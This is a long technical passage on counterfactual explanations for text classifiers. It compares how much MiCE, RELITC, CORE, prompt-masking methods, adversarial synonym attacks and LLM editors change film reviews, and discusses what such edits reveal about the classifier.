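The editor uses the label to predict the missing text, so it learns which phrases go with which label. To edit a negative review, MiCE hides the important tokens in the same way but puts "positive" in front. The editor might then complete "The dialogue was ___ and the music ___" with praise. A blank can hold any number of words, so the editor can replace one word with a phrase or a phrase with one word.

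#### Choosing how much to hide

If MiCE hides too little, the label won't change. If it hides too much, the editor writes a largely new review. MiCE looks for the smallest sufficient share between 0% and 55% with a binary search, which tests the middle of the range and then discards half of it. At each share, the editor writes 15 versions and the classifier labels them all. For a 230-token review, the search might go like this:

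| Share hidden | Tokens hidden | Did any version flip the label? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.5% | 63 | Yes | Hide less |
| 13.8% | 32 | No | Hide more |
| 20.6% | 47 | Yes | Hide less |
| 17.2% | 40 | Yes | Stop |

Four tests narrow the range to about 3.4% of the review, or eight tokens. The search relies on the assumption that hiding more text makes a flip more likely. This is generally reasonable, but the editor samples its words at random, so a share of 13.8% might fail only because all 15 versions happened to be weak. The search would then not try a smaller share in that round.

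If no version flips the label, MiCE keeps the three that came closest and repeats the procedure on each, for up to three rounds in total. This is a beam search, like the one in HotFlip. MiCE stops as soon as it has a valid edit, so it doesn't use the remaining rounds to look for a smaller one.

#### What the search costs

The first round starts from one text and requires 60 sequences from the editor and 60 forward passes through the classifier. Each later round starts from three texts and requires 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 of each, plus three gradient computations. A review that goes through all three rounds therefore needs 420 edited versions.

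Ross and colleagues report that MiCE takes an average of about 15 seconds to edit an IMDb review, and that calculating how predictable the edited text is takes another 16.5 seconds. Because of these run times, they tested MiCE on 5,000 of the 25,000 reviews in the test set. Editing those 5,000 would take about 21 hours at the average speed.

Long texts also caused problems for the editor, T5. It was originally trained to fill blanks in texts with only 15% of the tokens hidden, and its output tended to break down after the 28th blank. Ross and colleagues therefore merged blanks that were only one or two tokens apart, which reduced the number of blanks but also hid words that the gradient hadn't selected.

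### Does a 40-word edit still explain anything?

MiCE flipped the label of all 5,000 reviews and changed 17.3% of the words on average, or about 40 words in a 230-word review. The edited reviews were about as predictable to T5 as the originals, with a loss ratio of 0.98.

An edit of this size shows a version of the review that the classifier would have labelled positive, and a reader can see what kinds of phrases the editor replaced. However, it doesn't show which replacements mattered. A reader can easily consider two changes separately, but there are about a trillion ways to keep some of 40 changes and undo the rest, and any number of those combinations might flip the label.

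The average also includes many very small edits, which pull it below the size of a typical edit. In a version of MiCE that changed 18.5% of the words on average, 902 of the 5,000 edits changed 5% or less, often by replacing a numerical rating. The other 4,098 edits must therefore have changed at least 21% on average, or about 49 words in a 230-word review.

#### What keeps the edits from being larger

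Ross and colleagues removed parts of MiCE to see what each contributed. The last column converts their averages to a 230-word review:

| Version | Words changed | Words in a 230-word review |
|---|---|---|
| Full MiCE | 17.3% | 40 |
| Hides random tokens during training | 25.7% | 59 |
| Gives the editor a label only during training | 32.7% | 75 |
| Uses T5 without further training | 36.0% | 83 |
| Gives the editor a label only while editing | 36.2% | 83 |
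| Never gives the editor a label | 36.9% | 85 |

Every version of MiCE flipped at least 99.4% of the labels. The flip rate is therefore almost useless for judging an editor that can change up to half the text and try hundreds of rewrites. Using the label and the gradient makes the edits smaller. An editor that isn't given the intended label may fill a blank with another complaint, so MiCE has to hide more of the review before the label flips.

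The label is useful only if the editor receives it during both training and editing. The editor learns from labeled training examples what "positive" in front of a review means, and the label it receives during editing then specifies which way to change the text.

#### Edits that are larger than necessary

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE's edits aren't necessarily irreducible, which they attribute to the cost of the search.

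Checking every subset of 40 changes would be impossible in practice, but a program could undo the changes one at a time and keep each reversal that didn't restore the original label. One pass would take about 40 classifier calls, fewer than MiCE's first round, and wouldn't need the editor. It could miss groups of changes that could be undone together without restoring the original label, but it would remove many of the unnecessary changes.

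But the program would also undo changes that only make the text coherent, like the experts' "pumped up" in the 25-word review. Some of the 40 words are therefore unnecessary, while others are needed to keep the text readable, and the edit distance counts both the same way.

### Smaller edits with the same approach

Later work shows that some of MiCE's changes are avoidable. *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Betti, Abrate and colleagues, 2023) introduced RELITC, which also hides important words and uses a language model to replace them. Its editor is a BERT model with half as many parameters as MiCE's T5. It fills one blank at a time, starting with the one it is most confident about, so more of the surrounding text is in place when it reaches the uncertain ones.

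On Yelp reviews averaging 111 words, the two methods compare as follows:

| Method | Labels flipped | Tokens hidden | Words changed | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 99.9% | 17.5% | 23.9% | 10.1 |
| RELITC | 94.3% | 17.1% | 12.4% | 8.8 |

Both methods hid almost the same share of the text, but RELITC changed only about half as many words as MiCE. This is probably mainly because RELITC puts exactly one token in each blank, whereas MiCE can write a phrase longer than the original. The comparison slightly favours RELITC, since the averages cover only successful edits and RELITC failed on more reviews, which may have been the difficult ones. But 6% of the reviews is too few to explain most of the difference.

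The choice of which words to hide also affects how many words RELITC changes. When Betti and colleagues scored word importance differently on a sample of 100 Yelp reviews, the share of words changed fell from 11.9% to 8.4%. At 8.4%, RELITC changes about nine words in a 111-word review, which a reader could plausibly look at one by one.

RELITC loses much of its speed advantage on longer texts. On Yelp sentences averaging eight words, RELITC took 0.28 seconds and MiCE took 1.09. The full reviews are about 14 times as long, but RELITC took 31 times as long to edit them, while MiCE took nine times as long. Filling blanks one at a time requires a separate run of the language model for each blank, and each run takes longer on longer text.

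In *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems*, Benoit Cea (2026) rebuilt MiCE because the original program depended on a discontinued software library. Benoit Cea tested the new version with two editors, one smaller than MiCE's T5 and one somewhat larger. Both flipped the classifier's prediction for every IMDb review in the test, with average edit sizes of 14.6% for the smaller editor and 13.3% for the larger one. It isn't clear that these edits were smaller than MiCE's, which averaged 17.3%, because Benoit Cea explained a different classifier and measured changes in characters instead of words. For example, changing "bored" to "bores" replaces one character out of five but a whole word.

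### How people revise the same kind of review

People who revise film reviews make changes of around 40 words, so an edit of that size doesn't necessarily mean the search has failed. Kaushik and colleagues recruited US crowd workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and told them to reverse each review's opinion coherently, without unnecessary changes. Workers received $0.65 per revision, which took about five minutes in pilot tests.

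The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, either because the sentiment hadn't changed or because the text was spam. For 60 of the 2,500 reviews, they accepted neither of the two revisions. They also identified eight common kinds of edit. Two of these are the sarcastic quotation marks and changed ratings mentioned earlier, and the other six are:

| Kind of edit | Original | Revision |
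|---|---|---|
| Turning a fact into a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Inserting a modifier | "landscape" | "predictable landscape" |
| Replacing a modifier | "highly fascinating" | "highly expected" |
| Inserting a phrase | "hardly any action" | "hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" |
| Weakening a claim | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
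| Changing the perspective | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |

Only the replaced modifier resembles an antonym swap, and even there "expected" isn't the opposite of "fascinating". Several edits keep the original words but change what they imply. A program that replaces one word with another can't add "supposed to be", but an editor that fills blanks of any length can if the blank is in the right place.

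The workers changed most of the text that expressed an opinion. Kaushik and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on about 1,700 original reviews, and it labelled 87.4% of the original test reviews correctly. When they removed the worker-edited passages from the training reviews, its accuracy fell to 49.2%, no better than guessing. Simpler classifiers still reached up to 60.2%, so some clues remained, but evidently little sentiment was left for BERT to learn from.

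Even these revisions differed detectably from the original reviews. Another BERT model, trained to tell the two apart, was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One possible reason is that the workers favoured certain words, such as "bad" and "great". A reader might not notice such a pattern, so a trained classifier is a stricter test of plausibility than asking whether a person could have written the text.

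#### Comparing MiCE with human editors

Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human edits on 76 IMDb reviews from a different collection, which other researchers had revised by hand to reverse the opinion. They chose reviews for which the human revision also flipped their classifier's label. On average, people changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE changed 17.9%, or about 34 and 41 words in a 230-word review.

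So even careful people change about one word in seven. This makes MiCE's average look much more reasonable if the goal is a review that consistently expresses the opposite opinion. But it doesn't show that flipping a classifier's label takes that many changes. The human editors were trying to change what the review said, and they had no reason to stop when the label flipped.

MiCE and the human editors also changed different parts of the reviews. On average, MiCE changed 29.8% of the original words that the humans changed. MiCE changed 17.9% of the words overall, so picking them at random would have matched about 18% of the human choices. The agreement is therefore only somewhat better than chance.

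People don't agree closely with each other about where to edit either. For the crowd workers, the overlap was 25.5% of the positions that either worker had edited. Converting MiCE's result to the same measure gives roughly 16%. The two figures come from different reviews and count insertions differently, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that MiCE's edits overlap less with a person's than two people's edits overlap with each other.

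Ross and colleagues point out that MiCE's edits explain what the classifier responds to and need not match edits meant to change the true label, so the low overlap isn't necessarily a fault. It is a problem only for someone who expects the edits to show what a sensible reader would have changed.

### Choosing sentences before editing

Much of a long review is plot summary, so an editing program can narrow its search by first finding the sentences that express an opinion. If a 230-word review has three such sentences of 21 words each, restricting a 12-word edit to them cuts the number of ways to choose the positions from about 3 × 10^19 to about 3 × 10^12. The reader also has only three sentences to compare with the original.

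CORE, by Dixit and colleagues, instead uses each selected sentence as a query to search about eight million sentences from film and business reviews for similar ones with the opposite sentiment. For a complaint about a boring sequel, it might find praise for a delightful trailer. CORE then extracts the useful words from the results and gives them to GPT-3 with the full review and instructions to make only a few changes.

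Dixit and colleagues search for sentences because they got poor results when they searched for whole reviews. The retrieval model represents each text as one vector, and a vector for a long review mixes the opinion with everything else in it. Splitting the reviews into sentences avoids much of this mixing.

However, CORE doesn't restrict GPT-3 to the sentences it selected. The model may edit any part of the review, and its edits turned out to be large. Dixit and colleagues report these average shares of words changed on the IMDb reviews that crowd workers had also revised:

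| Editor | Words changed |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 15.6% |
| MiCE | 19.5% |
| CORE | 50.6% |

For an average IMDb review of 233 words, CORE's figure corresponds to about 118 words. At that point, comparing the two versions line by line is hardly easier than reading two different reviews. Dixit and colleagues also checked a sample by hand and found that 41% of the edited film reviews didn't have the intended sentiment.

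These results would be bad for an explanation method, but CORE was designed to create varied training data, for which large differences can be useful. A classifier trained on IMDb labelled 84.6% of SST-2 sentences correctly. Adding CORE's edited reviews to the training data raised this to 90.8%, while adding the crowd workers' revisions raised it to 88.2%. The classifier apparently learned more about sentiment in general from CORE's more varied edits, despite their incorrect labels.

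The useful part of CORE for explanations is selecting sentences, and a program would have to enforce the selection to get the savings. This restriction would also make the explanations less precise, because it could hide other text the classifier relied on. For example, if the classifier relied on both the opinions and an actor's name in the plot summary, an editor limited to the opinion sentences could not reveal the name's influence. It would compensate by making the opinions more positive than necessary, and the explanation would wrongly suggest that only the opinions mattered.

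### Explaining a long prompt by masking sentences

Prompt-counterfactual explanations, introduced by Goethals and colleagues, mask parts of a prompt with underscores instead of rewriting them. A language model generates a text from the prompt, and a classifier classifies that text, for instance as toxic or negative. An explanation is an irreducible set of parts of the prompt, such as words or sentences, that changes the result when masked.

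Language models can produce different texts from the same prompt, so one run isn't enough to show that a piece of the prompt matters. Goethals and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories were negative, but some were positive. Removing "horrible" raised the average sentiment above zero. Many stories were still negative, though, so the word explains the average result but not the result of any particular run.

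Their program searches for explanations like this:

1. It runs the original prompt several times, usually ten, and averages the classifier's scores.
2. It masks each piece in turn and repeats the runs. If masking one piece moves the average past a chosen threshold, that piece is an explanation.
3. It tries combinations of the remaining pieces, starting with the smallest. When a combination works, it skips all larger ones that contain it.
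4. It stops after finding five explanations or after 60 seconds.

Because each test requires repeated runs, the choice between testing words and testing sentences matters a great deal. For a 230-word prompt, testing every word and every pair of words would take 26,565 tests, or 265,650 generated texts at ten per test. If the prompt has 11 sentences, testing every sentence and every pair of sentences would take only 66 tests, or 660 texts. Even for an ordinary classifier, which needs one run per test, the sentence search would take about 400 times fewer runs.

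Goethals and colleagues masked individual words in news headlines, and masking just over one word on average was enough to change the political leaning of the generated article. For longer story prompts, they masked whole sentences and needed to mask about 2.2 on average. The tasks differ in more than length, so this isn't a controlled comparison. For a few story prompts, the program ran out of time before finding an explanation.

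#### Reader effort and precision

Two sentences of a 230-word text contain about 42 words, almost exactly as many as MiCE changes in an average review, so the two explanations would be about equally large by edit distance. But a reader of the sentence-level explanation has only two places to look at, while MiCE's changes may be spread across the whole review. The number of separate places probably predicts the reader's effort better than the number of words does, though that would need testing on people. Goethals and colleagues call for user studies of whether such explanations are helpful.

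The reader loses detail. A masked sentence might contain one decisive word and 20 irrelevant ones, and the explanation doesn't distinguish them. It also doesn't show what could replace the sentence, which is the objection Ross and colleagues raised against highlighting. For the heist review, it might identify the sentence about the dialogue but not show whether "adequate" would have been enough to change the classifier's output or whether it would have taken "brilliant".

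Goethals and colleagues tested whether the explanations could guide a rewrite. Starting from prompts with an average negative-sentiment score of 0.39, they had a language model paraphrase the sentences in the explanations, which lowered the score to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31, so the explanations helped only slightly. In 31.6% of cases, the randomly chosen sentence was also part of the explanation, which makes the difference smaller. Paraphrasing may also make sentences more positive whichever ones are chosen.

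To recover some of the lost precision, they suggest searching first for sentences and then for words within them. If the first search finds two sentences with 42 words between them, testing those words singly and in pairs takes another 903 tests, for a total of 969, compared with 26,565 for a search over the whole text. This would work well when the evidence is concentrated in a few sentences. If a review instead has one mildly negative word in each of its 11 sentences, masking a few sentences may not change the label, and the program would have to mask most of the review before looking for individual words.

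## Small edits that flip the label and leave a contradictory review

In other long reviews, one word or number is enough to decide the label, even though nearly every sentence gives evidence for that label. A search that finds this word or number can flip the label with a tiny edit. The other sentences still support the old label, so the edited review contradicts itself.

### Ratings and other trigger words

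Ross and colleagues examined the 902 of MiCE's 5,000 IMDb edits that changed at most 5% of the words, looking for signs that the classifier had learned a simple shortcut.

In a 105-word film review, the reviewer admires the depth of the characters, calls the acting outstanding and the film fun, and ends with "7/10". MiCE changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the RoBERTa classifier labelled the review negative. The normalised edit distance is just under 0.01.

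To see whether ratings mattered in other reviews too, Ross and colleagues compared how often MiCE removed or inserted each token with how often the token occurred in the original reviews. These tokens stood out most:

| Label change | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| Positive to negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

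Nine of the table's 20 entries are ratings or plain numbers. Ross and colleagues suggest that when a review contains a score, the classifier may ignore everything else. The table is good evidence that the classifier relies on ratings, but it doesn't show how often a rating alone determines the label.

Ordinary words can have the same effect. Pope and Fern give the example of a 60-word review of an episode of the detective series *Columbo*. Their method CLOSS, which searches over combinations of replacements, changed "best" to "worst", producing the phrase "one of the worst Columbo episodes ever". BERT then labelled the review negative, although the text still described the plot as "ingenious all the way around" and the supporting actors as excellent. CLOSS also flipped BERT's label for another review by turning "this underrated movie" into "thisecrated movie", although the review still began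 with "absolutely fantastic!" and told people to watch the film.

Jung, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks*, report even smaller edits. Their method picks the word with the largest gradient and optimises its embedding to bring the target label's probability to 0.9, adding another word if one isn't enough. It then finds the real words nearest to the optimised embeddings. On the IMDb test set, it changed an average of 1.94 words with 100-dimensional embeddings and 1.52 with 300-dimensional ones. One reviewer was "pretty disappointed" by a late Audrey Hepburn film and found the actor John Ritter "just too pathetic here". Changing "pathetic" to "wonderful" made the label positive, but the review's first sentence still expressed disappointment.

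These averages are probably too favourable. The classifier was a small convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words, and its accuracy was only 85.4%. The method optimises the embeddings before looking up real words to match them, so the words may affect the classifier less than the optimised embeddings did. The paper gives no flip rate for the finished texts. The published examples are short reviews or extracts.

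### Synonym attacks on short and long reviews

Research on adversarial examples provides more evidence about length, because it tested several attacks on both short and long texts. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, which deletes each word in turn to see how much the classifier's output changes, then replaces the most influential words with synonyms, one after another, until the label flips. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) uses BERT itself to suggest replacements that fit the context, and filters out antonyms for sentiment tasks.

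The table gives the average share of words that each attack changed when the target was a BERT classifier. The approximate word counts in brackets are calculated from the average text lengths.

| Texts | Average words | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence film reviews | 20 | 16.7% (3) | not tested |
| News items | 43 | 22.0% (9) | 15.4% (7) |
| Yelp reviews | about 155 | 13.9% (21) | 4.1% (6) |
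| IMDb reviews | 215 | 6.1% (13) | 4.4% (9) |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 11.7% (104) | 1.1% (10) |

Between the short and long film reviews, the share of words TextFooler changes falls from 16.7% to 6.1%, but the number of changed words rises from 3 to 13, the same pattern as in the additive example. BERT-Attack's results fit this pattern less well, because the number of changed words stays between 6 and 10 while the texts become 20 times longer. The texts also differ in subject, so this isn't a clean comparison.

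*TextDecepter* (2020) describes an attack that uses only the classifier's label, not its confidence. It changed fewer than 7 words in an average 215-word IMDb review, and two to three words (10% to 16%) in single-sentence reviews. Its success rates were above 50%, but the average numbers of words changed may leave out the most resistant reviews.

BERT-Attack and TextFooler worked on most IMDb reviews. BERT-Attack lowered the classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%, and TextFooler lowered it to 13.6%. Long reviews therefore don't resist small edits if any edit that flips the label is accepted. Both attacks had to preserve the meaning of the text, so a search that can also use antonyms should generally need fewer changes.

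Li and colleagues conclude that the classifier labels long texts based on only a few words, unlike human readers. This doesn't quite follow, because changing a few words can flip a review with a small margin even if the classifier weighs all its words equally. But it is hard to believe that almost nine in ten reviews had such small margins, so the classifier probably does give some words far more weight than a human reader would.

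### Why a search succeeds where antonyms fail

Song and colleagues found that replacing the most influential word flipped fewer than 10% of the longer Amazon reviews, which seems to conflict with the results above. One reason for the difference is that the programs can make different replacements. The 230-word review from the additive example has a logit of 22 and takes 12 antonym swaps to flip. Suppose it ends with "9/10", which contributes 12 of the 22. If "2/10" contributes −12, changing the rating lowers the logit by 24, to −2, and flips the label in one step. Song and colleagues' program would replace "9/10" with a mask token, because the rating has no antonym in a dictionary. That would lower the logit only to 10, so the label would stay positive.

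An optimised search also tests many more edits. With 30 candidates per position, a 230-word review has 6,900 single-word edits and a 20-word sentence has 600. If one edit in a thousand flips the label, the review has about seven such edits and the sentence has 0.6 on average. Trying one antonym for each of the review's 38 sentiment words would find only 0.04 such edits on average.

The typical replacement can therefore have little effect while the best of several thousand has a large one. A longer text tends to have a larger margin, which makes its label harder to flip, but it also gives the search more places to find a trigger word.

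This also helps explain why small edits can flip the label despite the evidence that long reviews are redundant. Many passages may support the label, but one feature can still outweigh them all when a search reverses it. A small edit that flips the label and also reverses the reviewer's opinion is still hard to find, because the opinion depends on all the passages that express it.

### Accurate about the classifier, misleading about the review

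Whether the change from "7/10" to "4/10" is a good explanation depends on what someone wants to know. It is accurate, since changing only the rating flips the classifier's label. A developer who sees this can remove the ratings from the test reviews and measure how much accuracy falls.

The contradiction is also useful to the developer. In most reviews, the rating and the text agree, so the label alone doesn't show which one the classifier relies on. An edit that makes both negative doesn't show this either. The developer can tell only when the two conflict, so a more coherent edit wouldn't test this.

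Ross and colleagues tested this kind of debugging by planting a fault in a classifier that answered multiple-choice questions about passages from English exams. In 10% of the training examples, they inserted the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer, to teach the classifier to look for the phrase. Test accuracy did not reveal the fault, because it was 84% both with and without it.

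In one passage, all four of a man's children went to university. MiCE inserted the planted phrase "interesting to note that" before a statement about three of them, and the classifier's answer to how many had gone changed from "All" to "Three", even though the passage still said that all of them had. Across the test, 17.2% of MiCE's edits contained the phrase. A method that highlights important words couldn't have found it in passages where it didn't already occur.

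But the rating edit may mislead someone who wants to know why the film review counts as positive. The reviewer liked the film because of its characters and acting, and the rating only summarises that opinion. A reader could easily take "it would have been negative with 4/10" as a statement about what was good or bad in the film. The *Columbo* edit is more misleading because it looks like an ordinary opinion, but the edited review gives no reason why the episode would be one of the worst and several reasons why it wouldn't be.

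The classifier has probably seen few reviews in training that praise everything about a film and then give it 4/10, because few people write them. Its label for such a review may therefore be poor evidence of how it classifies ordinary ones. Ross and colleagues wanted fluent edits partly to ensure that the label didn't change merely because the edited text was unlike real text. But a review is still fluent after its rating is changed to 4/10, so their fluency measure doesn't rule this out.

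Making edits more realistic can also hide a fault in the classifier. When Jung and colleagues only maximised the target label's probability, their method changed "one of the best movies of the year" to "one of the Feroz movies of the year", and the label became negative. Feroz is an actor's name. They then added a term that keeps the classifier's logits close to those of real texts with the target label, and the method wrote "mediocre" instead. This edit is much easier to understand, but it no longer shows that the classifier treats an actor's name as a sign of a bad film, which a developer would want to know.

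Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025) describe a similar conflict in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*. They argue that people learn nothing about a classifier from a plausible edit that doesn't reflect how it works, while an edit that does may be too unrealistic, especially in specialist fields. They call for a balance, but for a film review it may be better to produce two edits: the smallest one for a developer to use as a test, and a coherent rewrite for someone interested in the review. Readers may misunderstand the small edit if they aren't told that it is a test of the classifier.

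### How length hides a contradiction

The usual measures of minimality and plausibility penalise these edits little, and least in long reviews, because averaging over tokens dilutes a single mistake, as it does in the plausibility term of the optimisation problem. Suppose the average loss is 2 per token and one odd word adds 5. The loss ratio then rises by 12.5% in a 20-token text but by only about 1% in a 230-token one, and the share of words changed falls from 5% to 0.4%. A 230-token review could contain 11 such words and still have a better ratio than the 20-token text with one. An increase of 1% is also small compared with the difference between MiCE and human editors, whose average ratios were 0.949 and 1.01 in the 76 reviews that Ross and colleagues used to compare them.

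A filter based on the loss ratio also becomes more lenient as texts get longer. TCE-Search's limit of 1.5, if applied to these whole texts, would allow four odd words in the short text and 46 in the long one.

Averaging the loss over only the 20 tokens around an edit would solve part of the problem, because an odd word would then raise the ratio by about the same amount in either text. It would probably still miss the changed rating, because "4/10" is a normal way to end a review, and a language model may assign it only a slightly lower probability than "7/10", even after a page of praise. The edit would score almost perfectly on both measures, and a researcher who compared methods by their average scores would have no reason to look at it.

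### Many edits for one review

A long review can also have many valid edits that suggest different explanations. One edit to the heist review might change the rating, another the comments on the dialogue and music, and a third an actor's name. If all three flip the label, each is accurate, but someone who sees only one may think it identifies the reason for the label. Ross and colleagues, discussing the low overlap between MiCE's edits and human ones, suggest that a single input may have several informative edits.

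A developer can reduce this problem by looking at many reviews. Only 17.2% of MiCE's edits contained the planted phrase, so a single edit would probably have missed it, but ten edits chosen at random have about an 85% chance of including it at least once. Someone who wants an explanation of one review can't make up for a missing edit by looking at other people's reviews.

#### Editing the edited review

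An editor can also make larger edits than necessary, which is hard to detect without knowing the smallest possible edit. *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals* (Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by feeding the edited review back to the editor to flip the label again.

Suppose the first edit changes 10 words to turn a positive review A into a negative review B. Undoing those 10 changes would turn B back into A, so the editor never needs more than 10 changes to make B positive. If it makes 14, it has missed an edit that was at least four words smaller. The inconsistency of the editor *f* on a text *x* is

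inc(f, x) = max(0, d(f(f(x)), f(x)) − d(f(x), x))

where *d* is the word-level edit distance. In the example, the result is 14 − 10 = 4. If the second edit changed only six words, the inconsistency would be zero. That wouldn't prove that either edit was the smallest, so the measure can reveal a fault but can't show that there is none.

Filandrianos and colleagues repeated the procedure on 500 IMDb reviews with an average of 204 tokens. They tested MiCE, TextFooler and Polyjuice, a general-purpose editor based on GPT-2 that doesn't consult the classifier. The table shows the inconsistency, averaged over the number of repetitions, and the flip rates:

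| Result | MiCE | Polyjuice | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency after 1 repetition | 0.86 | 6.21 | 0.01 |
| Inconsistency after 2 repetitions | 5.95 | 4.65 | 0.33 |
| Inconsistency after 9 repetitions | 4.73 | 2.22 | 0.49 |
| Flip rate, first edit | 100% | 87.5% | 62.0% |
| Flip rate after 9 steps | 85.6% | 96.8% | 78.7% |

MiCE looks almost consistent after one repetition, but its average after two implies that the second repetition added about 11 words. The first repetition returns the review to its original label, and the second moves it away again. Filandrianos and colleagues found that MiCE did worse whenever it had to move a review away from its original label. They suggest that leftover pieces of the original review shift the classifier's prediction back towards that label. In one example, MiCE left several positive phrases in a review that it had made negative. These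 contradictions therefore make an edit easy to reverse, so MiCE looks more consistent after the first repetition than it is.

MiCE flipped the label on every original review, but after repeated editing it failed on about one in seven.

Polyjuice instead erased more than 70% of the text in 83% of its first two rounds of edits, and its edited reviews averaged 29 tokens. Filandrianos and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of possible edits in a long text, which Polyjuice has to search without information about what affects the classifier's output. It became more consistent once the reviews were short. A very short review has less room for contradictions, but little of the original remains for comparison.

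TextFooler was the most consistent because it makes controlled synonym replacements, but it initially flipped only 62% of the labels. Neither consistency nor a high flip rate is therefore sufficient on its own.

Whether repeated editing made MiCE's texts more or less fluent depends on which language model is used to score them. Perplexity, where lower is better, rose slightly from 4.25 to 4.45 with ordinary GPT-2, but fell from 16.5 to 14.6 with a version trained on IMDb reviews. Filandrianos and colleagues think that MiCE, which also learns from IMDb reviews, was moving the texts towards typical IMDb wording.

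### What readers prefer

Since these scores are unreliable, Dobiczek and colleagues asked people to judge edited sentences from the US central bank's speeches, minutes and press conferences. The sentences had a median length of 28 words, and a RoBERTa classifier labelled each one as favouring tighter monetary policy, looser policy, or neither.

The study compared Polyjuice, RELITC (which fills in important words one at a time) and PPLM, which steers GPT-2 much as GYC does. Each method edited the same 100 sentences. Native English speakers rated the fluency of the results from 1 to 5, with five ratings per edited text. Central-bank employees also rated the edits of five of the sentences for fluency and plausibility. An edit counted as plausible if it resembled real texts with the target label and the changes fitted the subject.

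| Result | RELITC | Polyjuice | PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised edit distance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Flip rate | 74% | 34% | 51% |
| Perplexity | 100.9 | 91.0 | 37.0 |
| Fluency, non-experts | 3.43 | 3.40 | 2.86 |
| Fluency, experts | 3.90 | 3.45 | 2.26 |
| Plausibility, experts | 2.12 | 2.45 | 1.83 |

People tended to find texts with smaller edits more fluent. Edit distance had a correlation of −0.21 with fluency for the non-experts and −0.56 for the experts. Perplexity had almost no correlation with the non-experts' ratings (−0.06) and ranked the three methods in the opposite order. PPLM had by far the best perplexity and the worst ratings.

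This is only modest evidence that readers prefer small edits. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ratings, and the non-experts rated RELITC and Polyjuice almost equally even though Polyjuice changed more than twice as much. PPLM often stopped mid-sentence, which would lower its fluency regardless of how much it changed. Smaller edits also keep more of the human writing, so they have fewer chances to introduce mistakes. The raters judged fluency, not whether an edit helped them understand the classifier.

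The experts' plausibility ratings are more worrying, with no method averaging above 2.45 out of 5. RELITC, the most fluent method, came second to Polyjuice. Some experts complained that RELITC had misused technical terms or made a sentence contradict itself. In one case, it changed "the expansion in economic activity is still robust" to say that "the impact of the response" was robust. The new sentence is grammatical, but the experts couldn't tell what it meant.

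They noticed such problems in texts with a median of 28 words, where it is easy to check an edit against the rest of the text. In a 230-word film review, a reader might have to remember praise from the first paragraph to notice that the verdict in the last one no longer follows. Long reviews could therefore get better fluency ratings than these short texts even if their contradictions were worse. To find out, researchers would have to ask readers specifically whether the review contains contradictions.

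## Language models as editors of long reviews

A contradiction arises when an editor changes one sentence and ignores the others. A large language model can avoid this by rewriting the whole review with the complete original as input. In the 25-word review that called a film "terrible" and "pure trash", MiCE replaced both insults but left the writer "still screwed up". When Nguyen and colleagues gave the same review to Llama 2, it also changed the ending, so that the writer is "still in awe". This version is consistent but takes five word edits instead of two, a normalised distance of 0.20 instead of 0.08.

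### From control codes to a single prompt

Polyjuice, from 2021, was an early editor of this kind. It is a GPT-2 model trained on triples of a sentence, an edited version of it, and a control code naming the kind of edit, such as "negation". Given a new sentence and a code, it makes that kind of edit to the sentence.

FIZLE, from 2024, needs no training. Its simpler version prompts a general-purpose language model once for a minimal edit that flips the label. A guided version first prompts the model for the important words, then prompts it to change as few of them as possible.

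Neither Polyjuice nor FIZLE consults the classifier being explained while editing. The language model reverses the meaning of the text, and the label changes only if the classifier reacts as expected. McAleese and Keane compared both methods with gradient-based ones on 1,000 short texts from SST-2 and 1,000 from QNLI, using GPT-4 Turbo for FIZLE. For QNLI, a BERT classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

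| Method | SST-2: labels flipped | SST-2: text changed | SST-2: perplexity | QNLI: labels flipped | QNLI: text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 14% | 653 | 88% | 8% |
| CLOSS | 96% | 25% | 489 | 99% | 5% |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 47% | 139 | 39% | 31% |
| FIZLE, one prompt | 88% | 30% | 277 | 42% | 23% |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 28% | 312 | 26% | 15% |

On film-review sentences, one prompt worked nearly as well as CLOSS, and its edits were more natural as measured by perplexity. On QNLI, the same prompt changed more than four times as much text as CLOSS but flipped fewer than half as many labels. McAleese and Keane suggest that for some tasks, an editor can't always tell which tokens matter without the classifier's gradients. Sentiment is probably an easy case because the classifier mostly responds to words that any reader would recognise as praise or criticism.

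Polyjuice had the lowest perplexity on SST-2, but McAleese and Keane attribute this to how little of the original it kept. A language model can always lower the perplexity of a text by replacing more of it with its own wording.

### One prompt on full-length reviews

Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 on 488 IMDb reviews that crowd workers and experts had also revised. The prompt contained one example edit. Another language model, Mistral 7B, rated the results from 1 to 5 for grammar and cohesiveness, meaning the logical flow of ideas.

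| Editor | Labels flipped | Words changed | Grammar | Cohesiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 66% | 23% | 4.80 | 4.63 |
| MiCE | 99% | 20% | 4.35 | 4.30 |
| Relaxed tokens (Guo and colleagues) | 97% | 25% | 3.47 | 3.61 |
| CREST | 71% | 33% | 3.89 | 3.53 |
| Crowd workers | 81% | 16% | 4.71 | 4.71 |
| Experts | 84% | 14% | 4.79 | 4.62 |

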